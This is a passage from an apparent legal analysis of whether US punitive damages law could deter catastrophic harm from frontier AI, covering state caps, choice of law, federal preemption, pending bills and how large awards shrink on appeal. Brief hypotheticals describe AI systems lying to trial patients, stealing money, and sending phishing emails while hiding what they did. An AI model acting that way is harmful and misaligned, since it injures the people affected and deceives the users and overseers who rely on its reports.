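In the drug trial, the AI lied to patients, but an AI is not an officer or director, so the patients would need evidence of what the company's executives knew. That requirement may be easier to meet for frontier models than for most products, because senior people usually decide when to release them. According to Ramakrishnan, the Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If a jury believed that, the family would have shown that an officer was involved.

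California also restricts punitive damages when the victim dies. The family can recover them for the death only after a felony conviction for the homicide. The victim's estate can seek the punitive damages she could have claimed, but it generally has no such claim if she died instantly. If the $100 million of harm in the running example consisted of ten instant deaths, the families might get no punitive damages.

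Texas allows punitive damages for gross negligence as well as fraud and malice. Gross negligence means that the defendant took an objectively extreme risk, given the probability and magnitude of the potential harm to others, and actually knew of the risk but went ahead with conscious indifference. A 1-in-a-million chance of extinction would probably fail this test, because in *Mobil Oil v. Ellender* (1998) the Texas Supreme Court took "extreme risk" to mean that serious injury to the plaintiff was likely, and excluded remote possibilities. On its own, the statute's wording seems well suited to near misses, because it counts harm to others and lets a huge magnitude make up for a low probability.

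A Texas jury must agree unanimously on both liability for punitive damages and the amount. Texas courts generally may not award punitive damages against a defendant because of someone else's crime. So if a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, the developer would usually owe no punitive damages in Texas, however careless it had been about misuse. If the AI system itself stole money, the developer could try the same defense, but it would have to persuade the court that software can commit a crime.

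Under the Florida Statutes' *Punitive damages; burden of proof*, a plaintiff must prove that she is entitled to punitive damages by clear and convincing evidence, but must prove the amount only by the greater weight of the evidence. A jury would therefore apply a lower standard to an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk when calculating the award than when deciding whether the developer had been reckless.

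### Is it reckless to release a model nobody can predict?

Weil doubts that plaintiffs will often meet the threshold, and wrote in 2024 that malice or recklessness is "unlikely to be provable in most cases of AI harm". In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he gives a reason why even negligence may be hard to prove. Some failures come from emergent behavior, which nobody designed and current science cannot predict or prevent. If there was no reasonable precaution to take, a court cannot fault the developer for omitting one, and recklessness would be harder still to prove.

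Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can fault the developer for releasing the model. A developer that says it could do nothing about the danger also admits that it knew about it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, allows punitive damages for reckless indifference to other people's rights, and a developer that uses this defense comes close to admitting such indifference. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health.

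But the absence of such cases also supports Weil's argument. Developers' lawyers can see the danger of pleading unpredictability, so they will say that the company tested the model and reasonably believed it was safe. The plaintiff then has to prove that somebody senior knew otherwise. So although Ramakrishnan is probably right about what would happen to a developer that pleaded unpredictability, Weil is probably right about most of the cases that will come to court.

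To show recklessness, plaintiffs could cite a 2023 public statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that AI poses a risk of extinction. Few chemical companies have said anything comparable about their products. However, the statement would not show that a developer knew a particular model was dangerous. Even a developer that knew its model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe might not be reckless in releasing it, because the chance may be too small. Jurors could more easily find recklessness if the developer had ignored a specific warning about the behavior that injured the plaintiff.

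The requirement of actual knowledge also gives developers a reason not to investigate risks. Suppose evaluators tell the developer in the running example that its release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Their report would be the plaintiffs' best exhibit. If the developer had never commissioned it, the release would be just as dangerous, but the developer would be better protected against punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries about this effect and notes that strict liability would only partly solve the problem, since evidence of what the company knew would still expose it to punitive damages. Legislatures could remove the problem by abolishing punitive damages, but he considers that a serious loss because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

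Dropping the recklessness requirement, as Weil proposes, would avoid the dispute. Weil argues that state courts, a state legislature, or Congress could make this change.

### How much a state allows

Some legislatures cap punitive damages at a flat amount. The Code of Virginia's *Limitation on recovery of punitive damages* (1987) limits the total against all defendants in an action to $350,000. Nobody may tell the jury about the limit, and the judge reduces any award that exceeds it. In *Donald B. Bavely v. Geneva Enters., Inc*, the Fairfax County Circuit Court found no controlling authority on whether the cap applied to each claim or to the whole lawsuit, and held that it applied to the lawsuit. Under that reading, if the $100 million of harm fell on 1,000 people and all of them joined one suit, they would share at most $350,000. If they sued separately, they could recover up to $350 million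 between them.

Other states use a multiple of the compensation. The Texas Legislature allows the greater of two amounts:

- twice the plaintiff's economic loss, plus an amount equal to her noneconomic loss (such as pain and suffering) up to $750,000; or
- $200,000.

A company that lost $10 million in a cyberattack could therefore receive up to $20 million in punitive damages, while a person with $10 million of pain and suffering and no economic loss could receive only $750,000. The cap does not apply if the defendant knowingly or intentionally committed a listed felony, such as murder, aggravated assault or serious theft. An AI system might do something that would be a felony if a person did it, but its developer would not usually have committed that felony knowingly.

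Florida ordinarily caps punitive damages at the greater of three times compensatory damages or $500,000, according to Faegre Drinker's *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases*. The cap rises to the greater of four times compensatory damages or $2 million if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its policymakers actually knew that the conduct was dangerous and likely to injure someone. No statutory cap applies if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so, according to FindLaw. A developer that rushed out a dangerous model to beat a competitor might face the fourfold cap, but it could argue that it also wanted to cure diseases and so did not act *solely* for money.

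Mississippi bases its limit on the defendant's net worth. LegalFix reproduces the lower tiers: 2% of net worth for a defendant worth $50 million or less, $2.5 million for one worth up to $100 million, and $3.75 million for one worth up to $500 million. The top tier is $20 million, for any defendant worth more than $1 billion. That is about 2% of net worth for a company just over the $1 billion threshold, but only 0.004% for one worth $500 billion. A cap based on wealth could in principle rise with the amount needed to deter a large company, but Mississippi's stops rising at a net worth far below that of a leading AI developer.

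Georgia normally caps punitive damages at $250,000, but there is no cap in product liability cases or where the defendant specifically intended to cause harm. In *Taylor v. Devereux Foundation* (2023), which concerned a sexual assault at a residential facility for young people, the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the reduction of a $50 million punitive award to $250,000. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, so an AI developer sued in Georgia would be arguing over whether punitive damages were capped at $250,000 or limited only by the Constitution.

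California, New York, Illinois and Delaware have no general cap on punitive damages, but Faegre Drinker cites a 1994 Delaware decision limiting them in product cases to companies that persistently distribute an inherently dangerous product, knowing that it injures consumers. Under that rule, a company whose model failed in a new way would have a good defense. Nebraska bars punitive damages completely. Washington, Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Hampshire generally allow them only where a statute provides for them. Microsoft and Amazon, which both work closely with frontier developers, are based in Washington.

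The table applies four of these caps to the running example. It assumes one lawsuit, $100 million of purely economic loss, a developer worth more than $1 billion, and no applicable exception for intent or greed.

| State | Most the cap allows | Ratio to compensation | Share of the $81 billion needed | Share of the $1 billion needed if extinction is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $300 million | 3:1 | 0.37% | 30% |
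| Texas | $200 million | 2:1 | 0.25% | 20% |
| Mississippi | $20 million | 0.2:1 | 0.025% | 2% |
| Virginia | $350,000 | 0.0035:1 | 0.0004% | 0.035% |

All four amounts are below the 9:1 constitutional limit, so plaintiffs in these states would gain little by winning a challenge to the Supreme Court's ratio. The Florida and Texas caps are above 1:1, however, so a judge could still reduce an award that complies with the cap to the amount of compensatory damages.

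Like the constitutional ratio, a cap based on compensation rewards only the prevention of ordinary accidents. In Texas, the developer would save $2 in punitive damages for each $1 of economic loss it prevented, but it would save nothing by reducing the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in a billion.

### One award for one course of conduct

Several states also restrict repeated punishment. Florida generally bars further punitive damages against a defendant once any state or federal court has awarded them for "the same act or single course of conduct". The defendant must establish the earlier award before trial. A judge can make an exception only on clear and convincing evidence that the earlier awards were totally insufficient to punish the defendant, and must then deduct them from the new award. In product liability cases, where Georgia has no cap on punitive damages, its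 courts can award them only once for the same act or omission.

The rule guards against duplicate punishment, but it works badly with Weil's formula, which divides the total among the plaintiffs. Suppose the first Floridian to reach a verdict lost $1 million. The formula would give her $810 million of the $81 billion, and Florida's cap would reduce that to $3 million. The other plaintiffs, who lost $99 million between them, could then get no punitive damages unless a judge found the $3 million totally insufficient. That finding should be easy to make for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but each later plaintiff would have to litigate the issue.

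The developer could also try to influence whose case is decided first, settling with anyone who might win a large award so that it loses first to someone with a small claim and a modest award. A one-award rule would fit the near-miss proposal better if the first court decided the whole award and divided it among all the victims, including those who had not yet sued.

### Which state's law applies?

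A developer may design a model in California, train it in Texas and release it in all 50 states. If the model injures someone in Virginia, that state's cap on punitive damages does not necessarily apply, because courts sometimes apply another state's law. They can also apply one state's law to compensatory damages and another's to punitive damages.

Most states apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the issue. For punitive damages, judges often give extra weight to where the misconduct took place, because the damages are meant to punish and deter it. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a heart monitor with a software defect burned a patient's heart during surgery in Washington, where punitive damages are generally unavailable. The Washington Court of Appeals applied the law of California, where the manufacturer had designed the monitor, and upheld $8.35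 million in punitive damages.

Plaintiffs can fare worse when a case has ties to several states. In 1979 a DC-10 crashed after taking off from Chicago, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas had designed the plane in California, which did not allow punitive damages for a wrongful death, but had its headquarters in Missouri, which did. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Chicago found that the two states had equally strong interests in having their law applied, so it applied the law of Illinois, where the plane had crashed, and the families could not recover punitive damages.

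Virginia and Georgia generally apply the law of the place where the injury happened. A Virginian who sued a California developer in Virginia would therefore face Virginia's $350,000 cap. She would probably do better to sue in California. A company can be sued on any claim in the state where it has its headquarters, and California judges compare how much each state's policy would suffer if they applied the other state's law. She could argue that California has a strong interest in punishing misconduct at a California company, while Virginia has little reason to protect that company from California law.

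The developer would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In that case, the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma law that protected a New York manufacturer from a claim over asbestos exposure in Oklahoma, because Oklahoma had an interest in limiting the liability of companies that did business there. Virginia could claim the same interest. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument if the misconduct was a decision made at the California headquarters, but neither side could be confident. After a national near miss, a court might apply different punitive damages rules to people who suffered the same injury from the same model.

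### Federal law and the nuclear precedent

Congress can override all of these state rules, and it has barred punitive damages for one kind of catastrophic risk. In 1974, Karen Silkwood, who worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, discovered that she and her apartment were contaminated. She died in a car crash soon afterwards. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages, and Kerr-McGee argued that federal regulation of nuclear safety ruled out the award. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1984 by five votes to four.

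Congress changed the law four years later. Under 42 U.S.C. 2210(s), part of the Price-Anderson Act, no court may award punitive damages over a nuclear incident against anyone whom the federal government has agreed to indemnify for it, meaning that the government has promised to cover what they owe. The bar protects, for example, the contractors that run nuclear weapons sites for the Department of Energy. It has some logic, because a punitive award that the government pays punishes taxpayers.

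Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model for AI. It limits what nuclear operators owe and requires them to buy insurance up to that limit. Weil objects that the public then bears the risk of anything worse. He thinks this is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Deterring a catastrophe, and not just compensating its victims, requires developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. If an AI law also copied the Act's bar on punitive damages, courts could not make the near-miss awards he proposes against any developer the government had agreed to indemnify.

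Several narrower federal rules could matter to AI companies. Plaintiffs suing the federal government for a tort cannot get punitive damages, so an accident involving a government-run AI system would probably lead to none. Vaccine makers that complied with federal requirements are usually exempt from punitive damages. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved do not owe punitive damages on claims arising from a terrorist attack. An AI system for detecting cyberattacks might qualify.

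### Bills that would widen liability

Most recent laws and bills on AI liability concern compensation, and few mention punitive damages. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant from arguing that it is not liable because the AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, and a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must still prove malice under section 3294. California's Senate Bill 243, also in force, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners.

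Two bills that Ramakrishnan lists would go further. Michigan's Senate Bill 760 would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue for damages, including punitive damages. Michigan courts generally do not award damages purely as punishment, so this would be a notable change. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

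Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which covers AI conduct that would be a tort if a person did it. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI to start a profitable internet business, and the AI sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen this, even if nobody could identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The bill would also let a jury attribute a mental state to the AI if the jury would infer one from the same behavior in a human. That would help a victim prove fraud and get compensation, but it would not obviously help her get punitive damages, because the AI's intent to deceive is not the developer's.

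In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would allow class actions, forbid forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to others. These provisions would bring more cases to court, while a case that goes to private arbitration may never reach a jury. But if a state adopted strict liability and kept its malice requirement and its cap, developers would still not have to pay for most of the risk of catastrophe.

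Illinois lawmakers have considered Senate Bill 3502, an AI product liability bill that would cover defective designs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February 2026.

### Bills that would narrow it

Illinois has also considered protecting developers from claims over the kind of harm that worries Weil. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a Wired report that critical harms include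 the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, and Cutinello describes it as the company's initiative.

The bill would still have allowed punitive damages against a reckless developer, since it excluded recklessness from the protection. It would mainly have limited compensation. A negligent developer would pay for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but might owe nothing for one that injured 100. In the drug trial, where the AI made 100 patients very ill, the company might escape all liability. For accidents of that size, the bill would also have blocked Weil's proposal to allow punitive damages without recklessness.

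The running example's $100 million of harm would be below the property damage threshold, so the developer would still have to pay for it unless at least 100 people had died or been seriously injured. Developers would therefore have good reason to prevent small accidents but less reason to prevent a small accident from becoming a large one.

On May 22, 2026, the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee after the bill missed a deadline. It will lapse when the current term ends in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first. CNHI reported that lawmakers had amended SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill for frontier developers, to clarify that it creates no civil liability.

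*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a narrower form of protection. Private organizations, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims when customers misused their models. This protection would apply if a terrorist used a model to attack a power grid, but apparently not if the model attacked the grid on its own initiative. The plan would give developers a reason to take precautions before an accident. Whether those precautions addressed catastrophic risk would depend on the certifiers, who would be competing for developers' business.

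Congress could narrow liability nationwide by preempting, or overriding, state law. The ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing many laws aimed specifically at AI, including special rules on civil liability. Its exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology would probably have preserved ordinary negligence claims, but probably not a state statute charging only AI developers for uninsurable risks. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and it never became law.

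President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot abolish state tort claims by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

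## How much of a large award is still owed after appeal?

Companies seldom pay a very large punitive award in full. Juries awarded a total of $11.1 billion in punitive damages in three well-known cases, over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder and the weedkiller Roundup. About $2.2 billion of that was still owed after appeal.

### What the trial judge can do

A company that loses a verdict first challenges it before the trial judge. In federal court, it has 28 days from the judgment to argue that no reasonable jury could have found it liable, that legal errors entitle it to a new trial, or that the award is too large. Tesla made all three arguments in August 2025, after a Miami jury ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software.

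If the evidence cannot support the amount of an award, the usual remedy is remittitur, in which the judge reduces it. In federal court, the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury trial requires the judge to let the plaintiff choose a new trial instead of the smaller sum. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explained this rule after cutting one plaintiff's punitive damages to $15,000.

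A plaintiff who refuses a reduced award and goes to a new trial risks getting even less. Owen Diaz, a Black man, sued Tesla over racial abuse at its factory in Fremont, California, where he had worked. In 2021 a jury awarded him $6.9 million in compensation and $130 million in punitive damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence disturbing but cut the awards to $1.5 million and $13.5 million. Diaz refused the reduced sum. In 2023 a second jury, which heard only evidence and witnesses from the first trial, awarded him $175,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, about a fifth of the total he had refused.

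Many courts do not offer plaintiffs the choice of a new trial when an award exceeds the constitutional limit, because a second jury could not lawfully exceed it either. The federal appeals court that covers Florida took this view in *Johansen v. Combustion Engineering* (1999), in which landowners near an old mine had won about $47,000 in compensation and $45 million in punitive damages. It let the trial judge reduce the punitive award to $4.35 million without the landowners' consent. If a jury awarded $81 billion in the running example, a judge could likewise cut it to $900 million or less, and the plaintiffs could only appeal.

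### Fresh review on appeal

Appeal judges usually leave a jury's findings alone if there was reasonable evidence for them. They treat punitive damages differently because of two U.S. Supreme Court decisions.

In *Honda v. Oberg* (1994), a man who had overturned an all-terrain vehicle won $5 million in punitive damages. Oregon's constitution barred judges from reducing a jury's award unless there was no evidence to support it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires some judicial check on the amount. Oregon's courts then reviewed the $5 million award and upheld it.

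*Cooper v. Leatherman* (2001) went further by requiring appeals courts to apply the guideposts themselves, without deferring to the trial judge. Cooper had advertised its new pocket tool with photographs of a modified Leatherman, and a jury awarded Leatherman $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the punitive award because the trial judge had not abused his discretion. The Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider without that deference, because the size of a punitive award is not a fact that a jury finds. The appeals court then cut the punitive damages to $500,000.

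The Court also considered whether the amount of punitive damages might be a fact if the purpose of the award was deterrence. It cited Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, and then the Phoenix experiment in which mock jurors ignored the chance that a defendant would escape liability. It concluded that juries do not normally attempt such a "finely tuned exercise of deterrence calibration". Because judges still defer to a jury's specific findings of fact, a state that wanted Weil's formula to survive appeal might have juries answer a separate question about the size of the risk. Judges would then decide for themselves whether an award based on that finding was constitutional.

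Trial judges in state courts apply the same standard. In May 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, in *Joy Slagel vs Liberty Mutual Insurance Company et al*, described the review as "exacting" and requiring an independent assessment of the evidence. A large award must therefore survive review by a trial judge and then, usually, a fresh review by a panel of appeal judges.

### Bonds, interest and settlement

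A plaintiff who wins a judgment can start seizing the defendant's assets before the appeal is over. To prevent this, the defendant normally posts an appeal bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank that the plaintiff will get her money if the appeal fails.

The bond required to delay collection during an appeal can matter more than the appeal itself. In 1985 a Houston jury ordered Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.5 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for interfering with Pennzoil's purchase of Getty Oil. Texas required a bond for the whole judgment, and nobody would write one that large. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and settled for $3 billion that December.

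Many states have since capped these bonds. Florida's limit is $50 million. Texas leaves punitive damages out of the calculation and never requires more than $25 million or half the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. California has no general cap, and a commercial bond there must cover one and a half times the judgment. A developer appealing a $1 billion judgment might need a $1.5 billion bond in California but only $50 million of security in Florida. A lower bond protects a company from having to settle a case it could win, but it also means that victims who win the appeal several years later may find that the developer has run out of money.

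Interest makes delay less profitable. In federal court the rate follows the yield on one-year Treasury securities. In California it is normally 10% a year in simple interest, so a developer that owed $900 million would owe another $90 million for each year of appeal. But interest on punitive damages usually begins at the judgment, so the developer owes no interest on them for the years between the release and the trial.

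The parties can settle at any point. Suppose the developer in the running example owes $1 billion, and both sides think the appeals court is equally likely to uphold that amount or cut it to $200 million. The judgment's expected value is then $600 million, and the parties will probably settle near that amount, or for less if the plaintiffs need the money soon. Settlement terms are often confidential. Diaz and Tesla, for example, settled in 2024 without disclosing how much Tesla paid.

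### The Exxon Valdez

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had a history of alcohol abuse and had left the bridge before a tricky course correction. His blood alcohol level was still high eleven hours after the spill. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup.

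In 1994 a jury awarded some plaintiffs $287 million in compensation; others had already settled for $22.6 million. The jury also awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon. As the Supreme Court issued new rulings on punitive damages, the federal appeals court twice sent the award back to the trial judge, who set it at $4 billion and then $4.5 billion. The appeals court reduced it to $2.5 billion in 2006, and in June 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million by five votes to three.

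The last figure equals the Court's estimate of the plaintiffs' compensable losses, a ratio of 1:1. The Court set this limit under maritime law, which federal judges largely make themselves, so it did not need to decide what the Constitution allowed. Justice David Souter objected mainly that punitive damages were unpredictable. He cited a study of state trials by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues in which the median ratio for jury awards was 0.62:1 but the average was 2.9:1, because a few juries had gone far higher. Souter concluded that a ratio of about 0.65:1 was typical for cases like Exxon's, and that 1:1 was a fair upper limit because it was above the median.

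Using the median ratio to set a limit is strange, because half of all awards are above the median by definition, and a typical ratio is little evidence of how much it takes to stop oil companies from putting alcoholics in charge of tankers. But it does produce a number that a company can predict. Souter refused to rely on the mock-jury research that Exxon had helped to pay for, although it supported his point about unpredictability.

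An AI developer might not get the same treatment. The 1:1 limit applied to conduct that was reckless at worst, and Justice Souter excluded cases involving malice, wrongs committed mainly for profit, or harm that was hard to detect. Garaffa (2008), in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, thought the opinion gave defendants only limited encouragement. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in part, asked whether the Court meant to signal that 1:1 would become the constitutional limit as well. The Court has not said that it will, but defense lawyers now cite the case to argue for that limit.

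In 2009, 20 years after the spill, the federal appeals court held that Exxon owed interest from 1996, which almost doubled the payment.

### Talcum powder and Roundup

In July 2018, a jury awarded the 22 women in *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* $550 million in compensation ($25 million each) and $4.14 billion in punitive damages. In 2020 the Missouri Court of Appeals reduced the punitive damages to about $1.62 billion, with $716 million against the parent company and $900 million against the subsidiary that sold the talcum powder. Johnson & Johnson paid about $2.5 billion in June 2021, including compensation and interest.

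The court seems to have reduced the punitive damages for lack of jurisdiction, not because they were excessive. It held that Missouri had no jurisdiction over the claims of two of the 22 women, or over the parent company in 15 others. Each remaining claim kept its full share of the jury's award. Five women still had claims against the parent, and they kept 5/22 of the $3.15 billion awarded against it, or $716 million. Twenty still had claims against the subsidiary, and they kept 20/22 of the $990 million awarded against it, or $900 million. Victims of an AI accident could avoid this problem by suing in the developer's home state, where the courts can hear everyone's claims against it.

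The Roundup case turned out very differently. Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a California couple who had used the weedkiller for decades, both developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In May 2019 an Oakland jury awarded them about $55 million in compensation and $1 billion each in punitive damages. Two months later the trial judge reduced the total to $86.7 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 2021, and in June 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Monsanto's appeal.

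In *Pilliod v. Monsanto*, the judge cut the compensation from $55 million to about $17 million, then allowed punitive damages of four times that, or roughly $69 million. The same ratio would have allowed $220 million if the compensation had not been cut. Reducing compensation by $1 can therefore save a defendant several more dollars in punitive damages, so defendants have good reason to contest damages for pain and suffering even when the punitive award is much larger.

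### Tesla and Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest of these cases to an AI accident. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, with Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

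McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and they took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for and should have used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention. In August 2025 the jury put the total loss at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million. If we ignore legal costs and the possibility of a smaller judgment, refusing that offer made sense if Tesla thought the chance of a $243 million judgment was below about one in four.

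Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the court doesn't seem to have ruled since.

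| If the appeals court | Punitive damages | Total Tesla owes, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| upholds everything | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| applies Florida's 3:1 cap to Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| allows a ratio of 1:1 | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| throws out the punitive damages | nothing | $42.6 million |
| reverses the finding of liability | nothing | nothing |

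Tesla's argument about the cap looks strong. The statute refers to the compensation awarded to each claimant, but Judge Bloom compared the $200 million with the full $129 million, of which Tesla owes only a third. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that under this approach, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would pay $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. In a 2023 tobacco case, the Florida Supreme Court used the smaller, net figure to judge whether an award was disproportionate, though it did not expressly interpret the cap. Tesla also says the parties agreed to a 3:1 limit before the trial. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs think the agreement refers to everyone's compensation, not just Tesla's share.

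The argument for a 1:1 ratio is weaker. Tesla (2025) stated in its post-trial motion that there was no precedent for a punitive award of $200 million at a ratio above 1:1, but in *Ingham* the Missouri court upheld $716 million at 5.7:1. Tesla had better examples, such as a software company's suit against Tata Consultancy Services, in which a federal appeals court cut punitive damages from $280 million to $140 million to reach 1:1.

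Tesla's treatment of comparable penalties is also open to challenge. Tesla calculated that the $200 million award was more than 9,500 times the $21,000 maximum federal fine for one defective vehicle. But according to the Chamber's brief, a related series of violations can cost a manufacturer up to $105 million, and the award is less than twice that. Frontier AI developers in California would have a much lower maximum to cite, because the state's 2025 transparency law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

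The argument that Tesla owes no punitive damages at all probably matters most to developers. In an earlier Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive damages claim because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with warnings. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, wants the federal court to rule out punitive damages whenever a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else. Judge Bloom thought *Banner* was different because the plaintiffs there had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

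The industry standard in frontier AI is whatever a handful of companies do. If they all ran the same inadequate tests, each could say it had complied. Most developers could also show that they had taken at least some steps to reduce the risk, and many accidents will involve a careless user. A ruling along these lines would not bind courts outside Florida, but developers' lawyers could quote much of it there.

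Even without such a ruling, dividing the blame reduces the award. If a jury in the running example found the developer 33% responsible for the $100 million of harm and the court counted only that share, a 9:1 limit would allow $297 million in punitive damages instead of $900 million.

### Ordinary awards and famous ones

| Case | Jury's punitive award | Punitive damages after appeal | Share surviving |
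|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez | $5 billion (1994) | $507.5 million (2008) | 10% |
| *Ingham* | $4.14 billion (2018) | $1.62 billion (2021) | 39% |
| *Pilliod* | $2 billion (2019) | $69 million (2022) | 3.5% |
| *Benavides* | $200 million (2025) | Appeal pending | Unknown |

These cases are famous because the awards were huge and the plaintiffs kept some of the money. Courts have thrown out other large awards entirely. In 2011 a Maryland jury awarded about $1 billion in punitive damages against ExxonMobil over a leaking gas station, and the state's highest court threw all of it out in 2013. Adding that case to the three finished ones lowers the share that survived from 20% to 18%. In 2017 a Los Angeles judge threw out a $417 million talc verdict, including $347 million in punitive damages, two months after the jury announced it. Such lists also omit cases that settle before trial. Carscoops'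 *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled many, most recently a suit over a fatal 2023 crash.

Typical awards are far smaller. The study by Eisenberg and colleagues that Souter relied on used state court trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001, mostly in large counties. Eisenberg and two co-authors later argued that Souter had misread the spread in the ratios. They said much of it came from cases with little compensation, where even a modest punitive award produces a high ratio. At the median ratio, the punitive award in the running example would be $62 million, less than the compensation.

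Viscusi and Benjamin McMichael studied the other extreme, punitive awards of at least $100 million. In 2014 they reported that these awards had become smaller after *State Farm*, which set the single-digit guideline, although a few enormous ones still dominated the total. The two $1 billion awards in *Pilliod* came 16 years after *State Farm*, so juries evidently still exceed the guideline by a wide margin, and it is mostly judges who enforce it.

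The best evidence on what defendants pay comes from Texas. David Hyman and colleagues matched jury verdicts with payments in medical malpractice cases from 1988 to 2003, using reports that insurers had to file with the state. They counted only cases in which the plaintiff received at least $25,000 in 1988 dollars. Three quarters of the plaintiffs received less than the verdict plus interest. The average reduction was 29%, but large verdicts were reduced by a greater percentage, and over half of the total money was never paid. When the verdict plus interest exceeded $2.5 million, 98% of plaintiffs received less than that amount, and the median reduction was 61%.

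The limits of the doctors' insurance policies explained more of the reductions than anything else. Remittitur, in which a judge reduces the award, explained only a small part. A large AI developer has far more money than a doctor, so these percentages probably overstate what it would save on a $10 million verdict, but they greatly understate what it would save on an $81 billion verdict.

Newer national figures are hard to find because the Bureau of Justice Statistics last surveyed civil trials for 2005. Marathon Strategies, a communications firm, counted 135 verdicts of at least $10 million against companies in 2024, worth a total of $31.3 billion. The count suggests that very large verdicts are no longer rare, but it combines compensation with punitive damages and leaves out any reductions made after the verdict.

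### The expected payout

A developer can estimate what it will pay in punitive damages by multiplying the chances and shares together:

E = s × l × m × A × v × c × d

- s is the chance that the victims sue and get as far as a verdict.
- l is the chance that the jury then finds the developer liable.
- m is the chance that a jury that has found it liable also finds malice or recklessness.
- A is the jury's punitive award.
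- v is the share of A that survives the trial judge, any state cap and the appeal.
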